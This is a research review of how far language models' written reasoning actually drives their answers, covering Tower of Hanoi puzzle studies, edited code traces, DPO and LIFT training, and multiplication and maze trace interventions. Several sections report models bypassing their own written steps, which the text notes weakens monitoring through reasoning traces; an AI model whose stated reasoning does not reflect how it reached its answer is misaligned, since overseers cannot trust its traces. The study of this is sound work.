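The models were prompted to write out the complete list of moves whenever they considered a solution in their thinking, which made the reasoning easy to search. A text-matching program looked for lists that began with "moves =" and for similar bracketed lists, removed comments and duplicates, and recorded how far into the reasoning each list appeared.

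A simulator then played each list of moves from the start. For every Hanoi move, it checked that both pegs existed, that the source peg held a disk, that the named disk was on top, and that it would not land on a smaller one. It recorded the first illegal move and the rule it broke. If all the moves were legal, it compared the final position with the goal.

Shojaee and colleagues did this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then wrote wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, it wrote wrong solutions before it found correct ones. With five to seven disks in Hanoi, the lists became slightly more accurate as the reasoning went on, but with eight or more, almost none were correct at any stage.

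The paper calls continued searching after a correct solution "overthinking". Its example is a two-disk Hanoi puzzle in which the model repeats the same three correct moves six times. But some of the repetition occurs because a line of the puzzle's goal seems to be missing a disk. The model quotes the line and twice goes back over its solution to decide what the line means.

In a two-pair River Crossing example, the simulator detects an error that a casual reader might miss. During its thinking, the model rejects a legal position three times as a rule violation, then accepts a position that does violate the rules. After the third crossing, actor 1 is on the far bank with agent 2, while agent 1 is still on the near bank. The model labels this plan correct and gives the same five crossings as its final answer.

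The extraction program needs complete lists, so it misses reasoning about single moves. The kind of claim extraction that Berdoz and colleagues use can check these smaller steps.

### The first wrong move

A ten-disk Hanoi solution gets the same score whether it goes wrong on its second move or its last, so Shojaee and colleagues also recorded where the first illegal move came. With ten disks it typically came around move 100 of 1,023. With eight disks it came around move 40 or 50 of 255 (the revised paper gives both figures). In River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, it came as early as move 4, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31.

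A small, constant error rate per move can make accuracy collapse suddenly as puzzles get larger. If a model gets each Tower of Hanoi move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle, it will solve the puzzle in 73% of runs with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and about 0.003% with ten.

The position of the first error can be used to test this explanation. If the error rate were constant, the first error would come at about the same point in any long puzzle. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest twelve-disk solution are the same as the shortest ten-disk solution, because both begin by moving the top ten disks to the third peg. So if the model was following the shortest route, it failed on moves that it had made correctly in the smaller puzzle. With only 25 runs per size, the exact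 positions are uncertain, but a constant error rate does not predict earlier errors in the larger puzzle.

The failures in River Crossing need another explanation, since 11 moves leave little room for small errors to build up. Shojaee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because the web contains few examples of them.

### The steps stayed as the model wrote them

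*The Illusion of Thinking* changed the question (X in the causal graph) by adding disks or checkers, then checked the written steps (M) and the answer (Y). It never replaced a move in a model's reasoning and then let the model continue.

Their results therefore show how often the steps are right, but not whether the answer depends on them. A model that copies its final list of moves from its reasoning can produce the same accuracy curves and first-failure positions as one that works the list out again. In the two-pair River Crossing example, the answer matches the reasoning exactly, but this shows only that the two are consistent.

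In one experiment, the researchers put an algorithm for solving Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. The collapse still came at about the same puzzle size. This is a useful result about following instructions, but it doesn't test the effect of intervening on the model's reasoning, because the researchers added the algorithm to the question and left the steps the model wrote unchanged.

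Critics objected that the models had probably already learned the Hanoi algorithm, so supplying it gave them no new information. For the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping, which they think is less familiar, and again found no meaningful improvement. However, the Checker Jumping algorithm they printed is a search that tries each possible move and backs out of dead ends. A model that follows it still has to find the solution, so the second test doesn't really measure whether models can carry out known steps.

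### Criticisms and replies

The most widely discussed objection concerned answer length. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus, estimated that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, a twelve-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens and a thirteen-disk solution about 82,000, which is over the 64,000-token limit.

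The token limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues that the models choose to stop early. The evidence is an output from someone else's replication, in which a model described the pattern and then wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first illegal move comes early in the list, whereas a model that only cut its answer short would have made legal moves until it stopped. They also removed Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. Their reply is convincing for runs that contain an illegal move, but it would be stronger with a count of how many runs failed that way and how many just stopped.

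Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution to fifteen-disk Hanoi, rather than for the moves themselves. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen concedes that there were too few trials for a strong statistical result. Shojaee and colleagues answer that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so producing one is weak evidence of reasoning. A program shows that a model can state the rule but doesn't test whether it can apply the rule hundreds of times without a mistake, as a list of moves does. Programs are also less practical for causal tests because they contain no intermediate positions to edit.

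The objection about River Crossing was more damaging. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, but the first version of the paper included such puzzles and counted every attempt as a failure. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. In their reply, Shojaee and colleagues understate the problem by describing it as a change in the puzzle's "dynamics". They add that the models mostly failed even on solvable puzzles, starting at three pairs.

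Blocks World had a smaller fault of the same kind. Lawsen noticed that the prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any legal solution. Finding a guaranteed shortest solution can be far harder than finding a good one, so a model that followed the prompt attempted a harder task than the one it was scored on. The prompt printed in the revised paper omits the word "minimum".

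Another objection was that models fail on long lists because they pick each token partly at random. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness switched off, and it did slightly worse. It solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% before. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but not a small error rate that builds up over a long list, because a model without randomness can still make mistakes.

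Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the first two objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers in Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from around eight disks. Output length was therefore not the whole problem, although errors can also build up over many short requests.

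In another test, two copies of the model took turns and did worse, beginning to struggle at four disks. In most trials they made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, so a simulator that checked only legality would have missed these failures.

River Crossing gave the opposite result once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute its difficulty to how few valid solutions it has.

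The large puzzle is also easier than its size suggests. With a four-person boat, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, until everyone is across. Each actor stays with their agent throughout, so this method can't break the safety rule. A three-person boat can't carry two pairs, so the solver has to plan. Success with 100 pairs and a four-person boat is good evidence that a model can repeat a pattern accurately, but weak evidence that it can plan 200 moves ahead.

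### Newer models

Models from 2026 do much better on some versions of these puzzles. *REPOT* tested three of these models on 775 newly generated problems from the same four families, with up to 14 Hanoi disks and 16 blocks. The models either wrote out a plan in text or wrote a program that printed one.

| Model | One written plan | Vote over eight written plans | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, medium thinking | 83.0% | 96.6% | 81.3% |
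| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no thinking | 44.1% | 75.9% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 17.9% | 24.4% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 11.6% | 37.5% | 86.3% |

These scores combine all four puzzles and all sizes, so they do not show where each model fails. With programs, most of the models solved at least 99% of the Hanoi and River Crossing problems. The scores for written plans probably understate what the models can do, because the experiment capped each output at 16,384 tokens, which Lawsen estimates is too short for an eleven-disk solution. The gain from voting is also hard to interpret, because the paper lists a sampling temperature of zero for every method, and eight attempts at that temperature should be nearly identical.

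The three models are not the largest of their generation, but larger models also have limits on such puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, among them Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. They report that accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that depended on the task.

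They take an abrupt fall as a sign that a model relies on rough shortcuts, and they expect real algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually. But their formula for the chance of success in Hanoi is the accuracy per move raised to the power 2^n − 1, which falls abruptly for any imperfect model.

Simulators can have errors too. Utsho and colleagues' rules for Checker Jumping allow a checker to jump only over one of the other colour. Their printed checking program tests only whether the middle square is occupied, so it would also accept a jump over a checker of the same colour.

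### Turning Hanoi into an intervention test

A puzzle like Tower of Hanoi can support a causal test if the model writes down the position as it goes. The following example is hypothetical.

Three disks, numbered from smallest to largest, start on peg A and must go to peg C. A model writes the first three moves of the shortest solution (disk 1 to C, disk 2 to B, disk 1 to B) and then the position: disk 3 on A, disks 1 and 2 on B, nothing on C. The next move is disk 3 to C.

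An experimenter now edits the written position so that disk 1 is on peg C, deletes everything after that position, and asks the model for the next move in the shortest solution from there. Disk 1 blocks peg C, so that move is disk 1 to peg B.

A simple answer rule gives the target for any position:

1. Start with the largest disk, whose target is peg C.
2. If the disk is already on its target, the next smaller disk has the same target. If it isn't, note the move that would take it there, and give the next smaller disk the remaining peg as its target, so that it is out of the way.
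3. Continue down to disk 1. The last move noted is the answer.

In the edited position, disk 3 is on A and needs to reach C, so disks 1 and 2 belong on B. Disk 2 is already there, but disk 1 is on C, so the answer is to move disk 1 to B. In the original position, disks 1 and 2 are both on B, and the only move noted is disk 3 to C.

A model that uses the edited position will answer "disk 1 to B". A model that continues with its old plan will answer "disk 3 to C", which is illegal in the edited position because disk 1 is in the way. Any other answer would indicate only that the edit disrupted the model. Ordinary simulator scoring would reverse these judgments, because it replays the moves from the start, which puts disk 1 on B and makes "disk 3 to C" correct.

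Repair is still possible here, because the edited position contradicts the third move, which put disk 1 on B. A model could use that contradiction to restore the original position. In Hanoi, though, the experimenter can avoid inserting an error by replacing the whole history with other legal moves, such as disk 1 to B, disk 2 to C and disk 1 to C. These moves are a poor start, but they break no rule and do not contradict the question, so the model has nothing to correct. Disks 1 and 2 are now on C, and the best next move is disk 1 to A. The model can't work out that move from the question alone, because the current position appears only in the written steps.

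### Why the next move works better than the full plan

A simulator accepts any legal list of moves that reaches the goal, and there are infinitely many. For example, a solver can move disk 1 from A to B and then to C instead of directly to C, which adds one move but is still valid. So if a model's plan changes after an edit, the change may be a response to the edit or just another valid solution. The final position doesn't distinguish between these, because every successful plan ends with all three disks on C.

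Asking for the shortest plan removes this ambiguity in Hanoi, where the shortest route to a full stack is unique. However, most of the moves in the plan may still provide no information about the edit. After the first edit above, for example, moving disk 1 to B restores the original position, and the remaining four moves are the ones the model would have made anyway.

Asking for one move makes the answer easy to guess. A Hanoi position never allows more than three legal moves, however many disks there are, so a model that picks a legal move at random will hit the target about a third of the time. The replacement history also helps with this problem. Its shortest solution begins with disk 1 to A, disk 2 to B and disk 1 to B, and a model choosing legal moves at random would produce all three only once in 27 attempts.

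The other puzzles are less suitable. In River Crossing the pairs are interchangeable, so if taking pair 1 across is a best first move, taking pair 2 is equally good, and there is no single target. In Checker Jumping, many edited positions have no solution. With two checkers of each colour, if both red ones slide forward at the start, the empty square ends up at the far left and nothing can move. Hanoi has no such dead ends, because a solver can reach the goal from any legal position. (Maze traces, on which some researchers train models, also let a program compute each position.)

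The three-disk Tower of Hanoi solution is so common in books and on the web that a model may recite it from memory. Starting from a random arrangement of more disks would make that less likely, but the model must still be able to find the best move without any edits.

Some evidence suggests that models can continue from a position they did not reach themselves. In a second experiment, *REPOT* followed a solver's correct plan for about a third of its length, inserted one wrong move, and had a model take over. Given only an error message, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the goal in 20.7% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 3.1%. When the prompt also described the current position, the rates rose to 83.1% and 40.4%. However, the wrong move was in the solver's plan, not the model's own reasoning. The score also counted any route to the goal, so it does not show whether the model's next move was the one the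 position implied.

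## Code execution traces, and why models do not follow edited steps

If someone pauses a running program and changes a variable's value, the remaining code determines what the program returns. Changing a value in a written record of the run therefore gives a definite target answer, which can be worked out without judgement. Somov and colleagues use this in one of their four tasks. In two of the others, the model marks the items of a checklist true or false, either to grade a chemistry answer or to fact-check a claim. In the remaining task, it writes a query to check a claim against a table.

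The functions come from *CRUXEval* (2024), a benchmark of 800 short Python functions, each with an input and the output Python returns for it. A language model wrote the functions, building each around one of 69 standard operations on text, lists or dictionaries. In the output-prediction task, a model predicts the output from the function and the input. Somov and colleagues use 788 items and also ask the model to write a trace, a line-by-line record of the variables' values, before it answers. The traces have 3 to 15 steps.

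### Changing a value in the trace

In the paper's example, a function sets y = x + 1 and returns y * 2. With the input 3, the trace shows y = 4 and the function returns 8. The experimenter changes the trace to y = 7 but not the code or the input. Running the remaining line on the new value gives 7 × 2 = 14, which is the target answer.

The text the model must continue ends with "Final Answer:", so the model has no room to object that 3 + 1 is not 7. As with the restaurant bill, 14 indicates use of the edited value, 8 indicates bypass or silent repair, and any other number indicates disruption or trouble with the remaining code. Because the outputs include many different numbers, strings and lists, a model will rarely produce the target output by chance.

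Somov and colleagues make this kind of counterfactual edit when the model's trace was right, and a correction edit when it was wrong. In their example of a correction, a function turns "hi" into capitals and adds an exclamation mark, but the model answers "hi!". They supply the correct trace, which contains "HI", and the target becomes "HI!". As with any correction, a model that ignores the trace and runs the code from scratch can give the same answer.

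Code traces also differ from the grading checklists in the same paper because the rule for getting the answer from the intermediate steps is part of the question. A grader can count the true items on a checklist without seeing the student's work, but getting 14 from y = 7 requires reading "return y * 2" in the code. An experimenter therefore can't hide the code to stop the model from bypassing the steps, since that would hide the rule as well.

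### What happens to the later lines

In both of the paper's examples, the edited variable is the last one in the trace. Somov and colleagues don't say what they do with the later lines when they edit an earlier value, and the choice could change the result.

Suppose a function sets y = x + 1, then z = y * 2, and returns z − 1. For x = 3, the trace shows y = 4 and z = 8, and the function returns 7. An experimenter changes y to 7.

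- If the experimenter recomputes the later line, the trace shows z = 14 and a model can read off what it needs for the target, 13.
- If the experimenter cuts the later line, the model has to work out z without writing anything down. This is easy here but hard when ten steps remain.
- If the later line stays as it was, a model that relies on the trace will probably read off z = 8 and answer 7, which looks like bypass.

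The printed traces also repeat each variable on every line, so the "hi" trace contains the input twice. An edit to one copy of a value may leave another in place. If Somov and colleagues left old values in the longer traces, the models that read traces most carefully could score lowest.

### Larger Qwen models follow edited traces less

Somov and colleagues tested twelve open models, with the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen models switched off. They report F_ID, the share of items on which the model's answer matches its own unedited trace, and F_Strong, the share on which the answer matches the trace both before and after the edit. The last column below is F_Strong divided by F_ID, or how often an answer that matched the original trace was followed by one that matched the edited trace.

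| Model | Matches own trace (F_ID) | Matches edited trace | Matches both (F_Strong) | F_Strong ÷ F_ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 33% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 55% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 41% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 22% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 61% |
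| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 72% |

Qwen3-235B was the most consistent of the twelve models before the edit, but afterwards fewer than one in five of its answers matched the trace. Among Qwen models with at least 8 billion parameters, larger models were less likely to stay consistent, though the 4-billion-parameter model doesn't fit this pattern. The Llama models show the opposite trend.

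### Bypass or inability

Somov and colleagues suggest that models with stronger code reasoning compute the answer directly from the function and the input, which are both still in the prompt (bypass). The alternative is inability, where a model tries to continue from y = 7 but gets the rest of the program wrong.

Inability is a good explanation for why the smallest models do not follow edited steps. Qwen-3 1.7B matched its own trace on only 26% of items even without an edit, so its failures after an edit are weak evidence about whether it used the trace. Inability is a poor explanation for Qwen3-235B's failures, because a model that can't multiply 7 by 2 shouldn't be able to multiply 4 by 2 either, and larger models should make fewer such mistakes.

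The case for bypass still has gaps. Somov and colleagues measured how well models do without any written steps on their other three tasks, but not on code, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 788 outputs Qwen3-235B could have predicted directly. The scores also treat all wrong answers alike. If the model bypasses the edited steps, it should return the original answer, 8, whereas if it is unable to follow them, its wrong answers should vary. Counting how often it returns the original answer would help to tell the two explanations apart.

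Ability doesn't fully explain how often models follow edited traces either. Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen-3 14B were about equally accurate at predicting outputs when they wrote their own traces (48% and 51%), but the Llama model stayed consistent with the edited trace 72% of the time and the Qwen model 41%.

Most models matched the target more often after counterfactual edits than after corrections, on code as well as on the other tasks. If models recomputed the answer from the code, they should do better after corrections, because the code and the corrected trace lead to the same output. They probably do worse because corrections occur only on items where the model's trace was wrong. These functions are harder, and the model may fail on them whether it follows the trace or recomputes the answer.

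An experimenter could separate the two explanations by removing the input and the lines that have already run, leaving only "y = 7" and "return y * 2". Without the 3, the model can't compute 8. A model that answers 14 here but 8 with the full prompt can carry out the rule and is bypassing or repairing the trace. A model that fails in both cases probably can't carry out the rule.

### Handing the last step to a program

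Somov and colleagues tried to rule out inability as the reason models do not follow edited steps by giving the model a tool that applies the answer rule. In chemistry grading, for example, the model copies the checklist into a tool call as a list of true and false values, and the tool's count becomes the model's answer.

Somov and colleagues compared the gap between F_ID and F_Strong with and without the tool for eight models of up to 8 billion parameters. With the tool, the gap was at most 0.03 for fact-checking and 0.04 for checking claims against tables. On chemistry grading, it was at most 0.02 for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, but two small models still had large gaps, 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B, which Somov and colleagues attributed to trouble writing the tool call.

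The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper reports different original gaps in different sections. For fact-checking, the tool section gives 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B and 0.62 for Qwen-3 1.7B, while the main results give 0.41 and 0.17. On chemistry grading, Falcon-3 3B's gap with the tool is the same as its gap without the tool in the main results, so it may not have improved at all.

Somov and colleagues conclude from this experiment that the gap is largely computational, meaning that the models had trouble working out the answer from the steps. But the tool both does the calculation for the model and stops it from giving its own answer. If a model had already reached a verdict from the claim, it could make the program return that verdict only by altering the checklist it had just read, whereas copying the checklist is easy. The gap would therefore shrink whether the models had been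 unable to compute the answer from the steps or had bypassed them.

A third possibility on the fact-checking task is that the models didn't infer the rule correctly. The instructions tell the model to base its verdict on the checklist but don't state how to combine the true and false items, so it has to infer this from the worked examples in the prompt. The tool has the rule built in.

In a better version, the program would compute 14 and show it to the model, which would then write its own final answer. The model would no longer have to do the arithmetic, so an answer of 8 would suggest either bypass or a deliberate rejection of the edit.

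The computational explanation and the bypass explanation can both be right if they apply to different cases. On chemistry grading, where the model must add up the checklist, the gap was only 0.06 to 0.13 for the three largest models, as one would expect if smaller models struggled with the sum. On code, the gap for the Qwen models mostly grew with size and reached 0.58. The tool experiment can't settle the code case because its published results include neither the code task nor the large models with the widest gaps.

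For code, the paper reports only accuracy with the tool on unedited traces. When a program computed the output from the model's trace, average accuracy fell from 40% to 30%, and Qwen3-235B's fell from 71% to 58%. Some of that drop may come from badly formed tool calls. The rest would mean that the models often answered correctly despite incorrect traces, which is evidence of bypass even without edits. Llama-3.1 70B also lost 13 points, so this kind of bypass isn't limited to the models that ignored edits most.

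### Telling the model to trust the steps

A model given y = 7 where the code gives 4 may reasonably treat the 7 as a mistake. Somov and colleagues therefore tested two stronger sets of instructions. One warns the model that someone may have altered the written steps, and tells it to follow the steps if they conflict with the question. The other calls the steps "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and adds that the model will be judged only on whether it follows them.

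The average effect across the eight smaller models was small. F_Strong rose from 0.34 to 0.36 on chemistry grading and from 0.27 to 0.32 on fact-checking, and fell slightly on the table task. The paper presents this as further support for the computational explanation, since instructions can't teach a model to calculate.

On fact-checking, the strongest instructions substantially raised F_Strong for some of the larger models in the full results: from 0.46 to 0.65 for Qwen-3 14B, from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1 70B. Qwen-3 32B's consistency with its own unedited checklist barely changed (0.85 before, 0.84 after). It could evidently apply the rule all along, and much of its earlier failure was bypass, in which it gave the claim priority over the checklist. Changing only the wording of the instructions removed a good part of that bypass on this task.

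Other models got worse. Qwen-3 8B fell from 0.31 to 0.21. Falcon-3 7B fell from 0.76 to 0.70 in the full results, although the paper's text reports a marked improvement from 0.46 to 0.62. Qwen3-235B fell from 0.10 to 0.01, and its ordinary accuracy dropped from 40% to zero. Guessing between the two possible verdicts would give about 50%, so the model had probably stopped writing its verdicts in a form the scoring program could read.

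On code, the instructions made almost no difference to Qwen3-235B, whose F_Strong stayed between 0.14 and 0.16. If the model were rejecting the edit as an obvious mistake, telling it to treat the trace as the truth should have helped. Perhaps short functions are so easy for the model that it computes their output despite the instruction. The result would also be the same if later lines of the trace still contained the old values, because a model that followed the instruction would then read the old answer from the trace.

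### Training on preferences

Somov and colleagues also trained two 8-billion-parameter models to follow edited steps, using direct preference optimization (DPO). This method uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, and minimises the average of

−log σ( β [ log π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

Here x is the prompt, π is the probability under the model in training, and π_ref is the probability under the model before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's increases from its starting value.

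The table gives the scores of Qwen-3 8B before and after training, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Accuracy | F_ID | F_Strong | F_Strong ÷ F_ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading (RiceChem) | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.73 | 83% → 85% |
| Fact-checking (AVeriTeC) | 0.63 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.31 → 0.29 | 43% → 31% |
| Table claims (TabFact) | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 68% → 79% |
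| Code (CRUXEval) | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.37 | 55% → 62% |

The rise on chemistry grading is the paper's best evidence that training helps, but the last column barely changes. When the model's grade matched its own checklist, its grade after the edit matched the edited checklist 83% of the time before training and 85% afterwards. Training had mostly made the model better at turning any checklist into a grade, edited or not, which again fits inability as the explanation on this task.

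On fact-checking, accuracy rose sharply while F_Strong fell slightly. A model can thus become much better at a task, and more consistent with its own steps, without becoming more responsive to changes in them. However, the size of the accuracy gain is doubtful, because another version of the results lists the same model's accuracy as 0.91 before training. If that figure is right, training hardly changed accuracy on this task.

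Performance on code improved modestly, by 7 points on F_Strong. The other model, Llama-3.1 8B, gained only 2 points on chemistry grading (0.27 to 0.29). Its code score rose from 0.22 to 0.34, but its results varied widely between training runs, partly because it had trouble following the answer format.

### LIFT

Researchers can also train on the interventions themselves. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replace one step of a model's reasoning with an unrelated fact and let the model write the rest again. The replacements come from a collection of about 350,000 general facts and simple sums. They then measure how much less likely the original answer has become:

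score = log p(answer | question, original steps) − log p(answer | question, changed steps)

A score of 0 means the replacement made no difference, and a score of 1 means the original answer became about 2.7 times less likely.

The training data consist of cases with scores between 0.5 and 8. Below that range, the model had usually ignored or corrected the replacement, and above it the text was usually incoherent. The model trains only on the text after the inserted step, so that it doesn't learn to write irrelevant facts. To protect accuracy, Swaroop and colleagues also add the correct answer to the end of the higher-scoring training examples. This works against teaching the model to follow the inserted step, because the model also learns to give the right answer after an irrelevant fact has disrupted its reasoning.

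Training on 1,000 questions raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 0.58 to 1.33 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.09 to 0.45 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. The comparison models had learned from correct answers alone. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K was 41% after LIFT and 50% in the comparison model, and the reported error ranges don't overlap.

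Accuracy drops sharply when training gives no weight to the correct answers. In that setting, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K reached 3.14, but the model solved only 39% of the problems, compared with 87% under the recommended settings.

An irrelevant fact doesn't point to a particular new answer, so LIFT could be teaching models to rely on their steps or just making them easier to confuse. Swaroop and colleagues found some evidence for the first explanation in a separate test, which cut the reasoning off at each step instead of inserting an irrelevant fact. The trained models depended more on the missing text, and for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the score measuring this dependence rose from 3.47 to 4.66.

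One of the paper's examples shows why a higher score isn't always better. The question is whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore at a funeral, and its text includes the facts that funerals are somber and rarely involve dancing, and that happy hardcore is a kind of dance music. Before LIFT, replacing any step left the answer's probability unchanged. After LIFT, each replacement made the answer about 20 times less likely. The facts in the question are enough to answer it, so a model whose answer depends this much on a single reasoning step has arguably become less reliable. None of the training or test questions involved code.

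### Should a model follow a step that contradicts the code?

A user who asks what f(3) returns wants the correct value, 8, so a model that answers 14 because someone edited its trace has made a mistake. Qwen3-235B is therefore a better assistant here than Llama-3.1 70B, although its F_Strong is much lower.

Somov and colleagues have a different use in mind, in which a doctor or teacher edits a checklist and expects the decision to change. A teacher who marks a rubric item false may know something that isn't in the student's answer, or may have the authority to decide, but an edit that changes the value of 3 + 1 is wrong no matter who makes it. A low score on code is therefore weak evidence that a model would ignore a teacher's edits. The results for chemistry grading, where the largest models mostly followed the edits, are more relevant.

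If a prompt says that the trace overrides the code, 14 is the answer the user asked for, and a model that still answers 8 has not followed the instructions. Without such instructions, the most useful response would be to point out that y should be 4, but the test prevents this by asking for only the answer.

The low score is still a problem for monitoring, because a programmer who reads a trace to explain a wrong prediction may not find the cause there.

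Some models are meant to continue from whatever state the trace gives. *Debugging code world models* (2026) describes models trained on records of real Python runs. Given a program and part of its trace, such a model predicts which line will run next and what values the variables will then have. If a variable in the trace is edited, the model should continue from the new value, just as a program does when a programmer changes a variable in a debugger and resumes the run. The trace format also suits edits because it marks unchanged variables with two dots instead of repeating their values, so fewer copies of the old value remain after an edit.

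Some evidence suggests that training on traces can produce this kind of dependence. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines a small task in which a model learns to write out the state after every move. When the experimenters changed the model's internal record of the current state, the next state it wrote changed too. Changing the move as well changed the result accordingly, so the edit hadn't forced one fixed answer. In another test, the inserted state came with a continuation that conflicted with the current move, and the model followed the move. These experiments show a model computing its next step from an altered state, although the edits changed internal activations rather than written text.

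## Arithmetic and maze traces whose every value can be computed

A capable model can often predict what a short Python function returns without using its own trace, so an unchanged answer after an edit to the trace is hard to interpret. Models are less able to skip the working in long multiplication. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to give products directly. It struggled with three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones, but its accuracy was nearly perfect with written working. A program can compute every value in that working, so each edit has a known target answer.

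Zhu and colleagues changed single values in a model's intermediate steps and found that the answer usually changed to match. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mazes using intermediate steps from other mazes, and these models did about as well as models trained on the correct steps, or better. The two results are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because the first experiment changed steps while a trained model was running and the second changed the steps that models learned from.

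### Changing a partial product

The working in Zhu and colleagues' experiment follows the long multiplication that children learn at school. The model multiplies the first number by each digit of the second, writes down a digit and a carry at every step, and then adds up the partial products. Here is the method for 47 × 36:

- 47 × 6: 7 × 6 = 42, so digit 2, carry 4. Then 4 × 6 + 4 = 28, so digit 8, carry 2. The partial product is 282.
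- 47 × 30: 7 × 3 = 21, so digit 1, carry 2. Then 4 × 3 + 2 = 14, so digit 4, carry 1. The partial product is 1,410.
- 282 + 1,410 = 1,692.

Suppose an experimenter changes 282 to 252, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. The second partial product is still 1,410, so the target answer is 252 + 1,410 = 1,662. If the edit has no effect on the model's answer, the answer will still be 1,692.

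Changing a carry tests more of the working. If the first carry is 6 instead of 4, the next step gives 24 + 6 = 30, the first partial product becomes 302, and the target becomes 302 + 1,410 = 1,712. The model has to use the edited carry in the next step and then follow the result through two more steps. This edit also leaves less of the old working in place. After the change to 252, the lines above still contain the digits 2 and 8, and a model that reads them will restore 282.

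Zhu and colleagues made one edit in each of 9,999 four-digit multiplications. They replaced a digit, a carry, a number in the final addition or the stated result with a number of the same length, then deleted the text that followed. The model's output matched the target in 7,383 cases (74%). This average mixes easy and hard edits, since after a change to the stated result the model only has to copy the new number into its answer.

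### Where the multiplication edits failed

| What went wrong | Cases | Share of all edits |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: the model skipped the written digits in an easy multiplication | 1,291 | 12.9% |
| Wrong sum of the partial products | 767 | 7.7% |
| Partial product did not match its own digits | 496 | 5.0% |
| Partial product copied wrongly into the sum | 6 | 0.1% |
| Other | 56 | 0.6% |

The shortcuts mostly occurred when the model multiplied by 0 or 1. In one example, an edit changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was working out 7967 × 1000. The next digit changed as it should, but the model still gave the partial product as 7,967,000. It had apparently copied 7967 from the question, which is easier than collecting the digits one by one.

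The model depends on its working for the multiplication as a whole, but it bypasses individual lines whose results it can get directly from the question. This may also partly explain the mismatched digits.

Zhu and colleagues ran the same test on a grid of numbers, where the model must find the path from the top left to the bottom right with the largest sum, moving only right or down. The intermediate steps form a second grid, where each entry is the largest sum of any path to that cell. The model computes each entry by adding the cell's number to the larger of the entries above and to the left. Edits succeeded clearly more often here than in multiplication.

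Some of those successes may come from models that ignored the edit, because not every edit changes the answer. Take a grid with 20 and 30 in the top row and 50 and 40 in the bottom row. The working gives the largest path sum to each cell, which is 20, 50, 70 and then 110, the answer. If an experimenter changes the 50 in the working to 58, the path through 70 still has the larger sum, so the answer is still 110 and a model that ignored the edit would pass. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping only the edits that change the answer.

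Two other tests show that the model depends more on the stored values than on the sentences around them. Training it on written steps with all the words removed did not lower its accuracy. Replacing the digits of each intermediate result with a single vector, unreadable as text, generally did not lower it either, although accuracy fell 9 points on one grid size.

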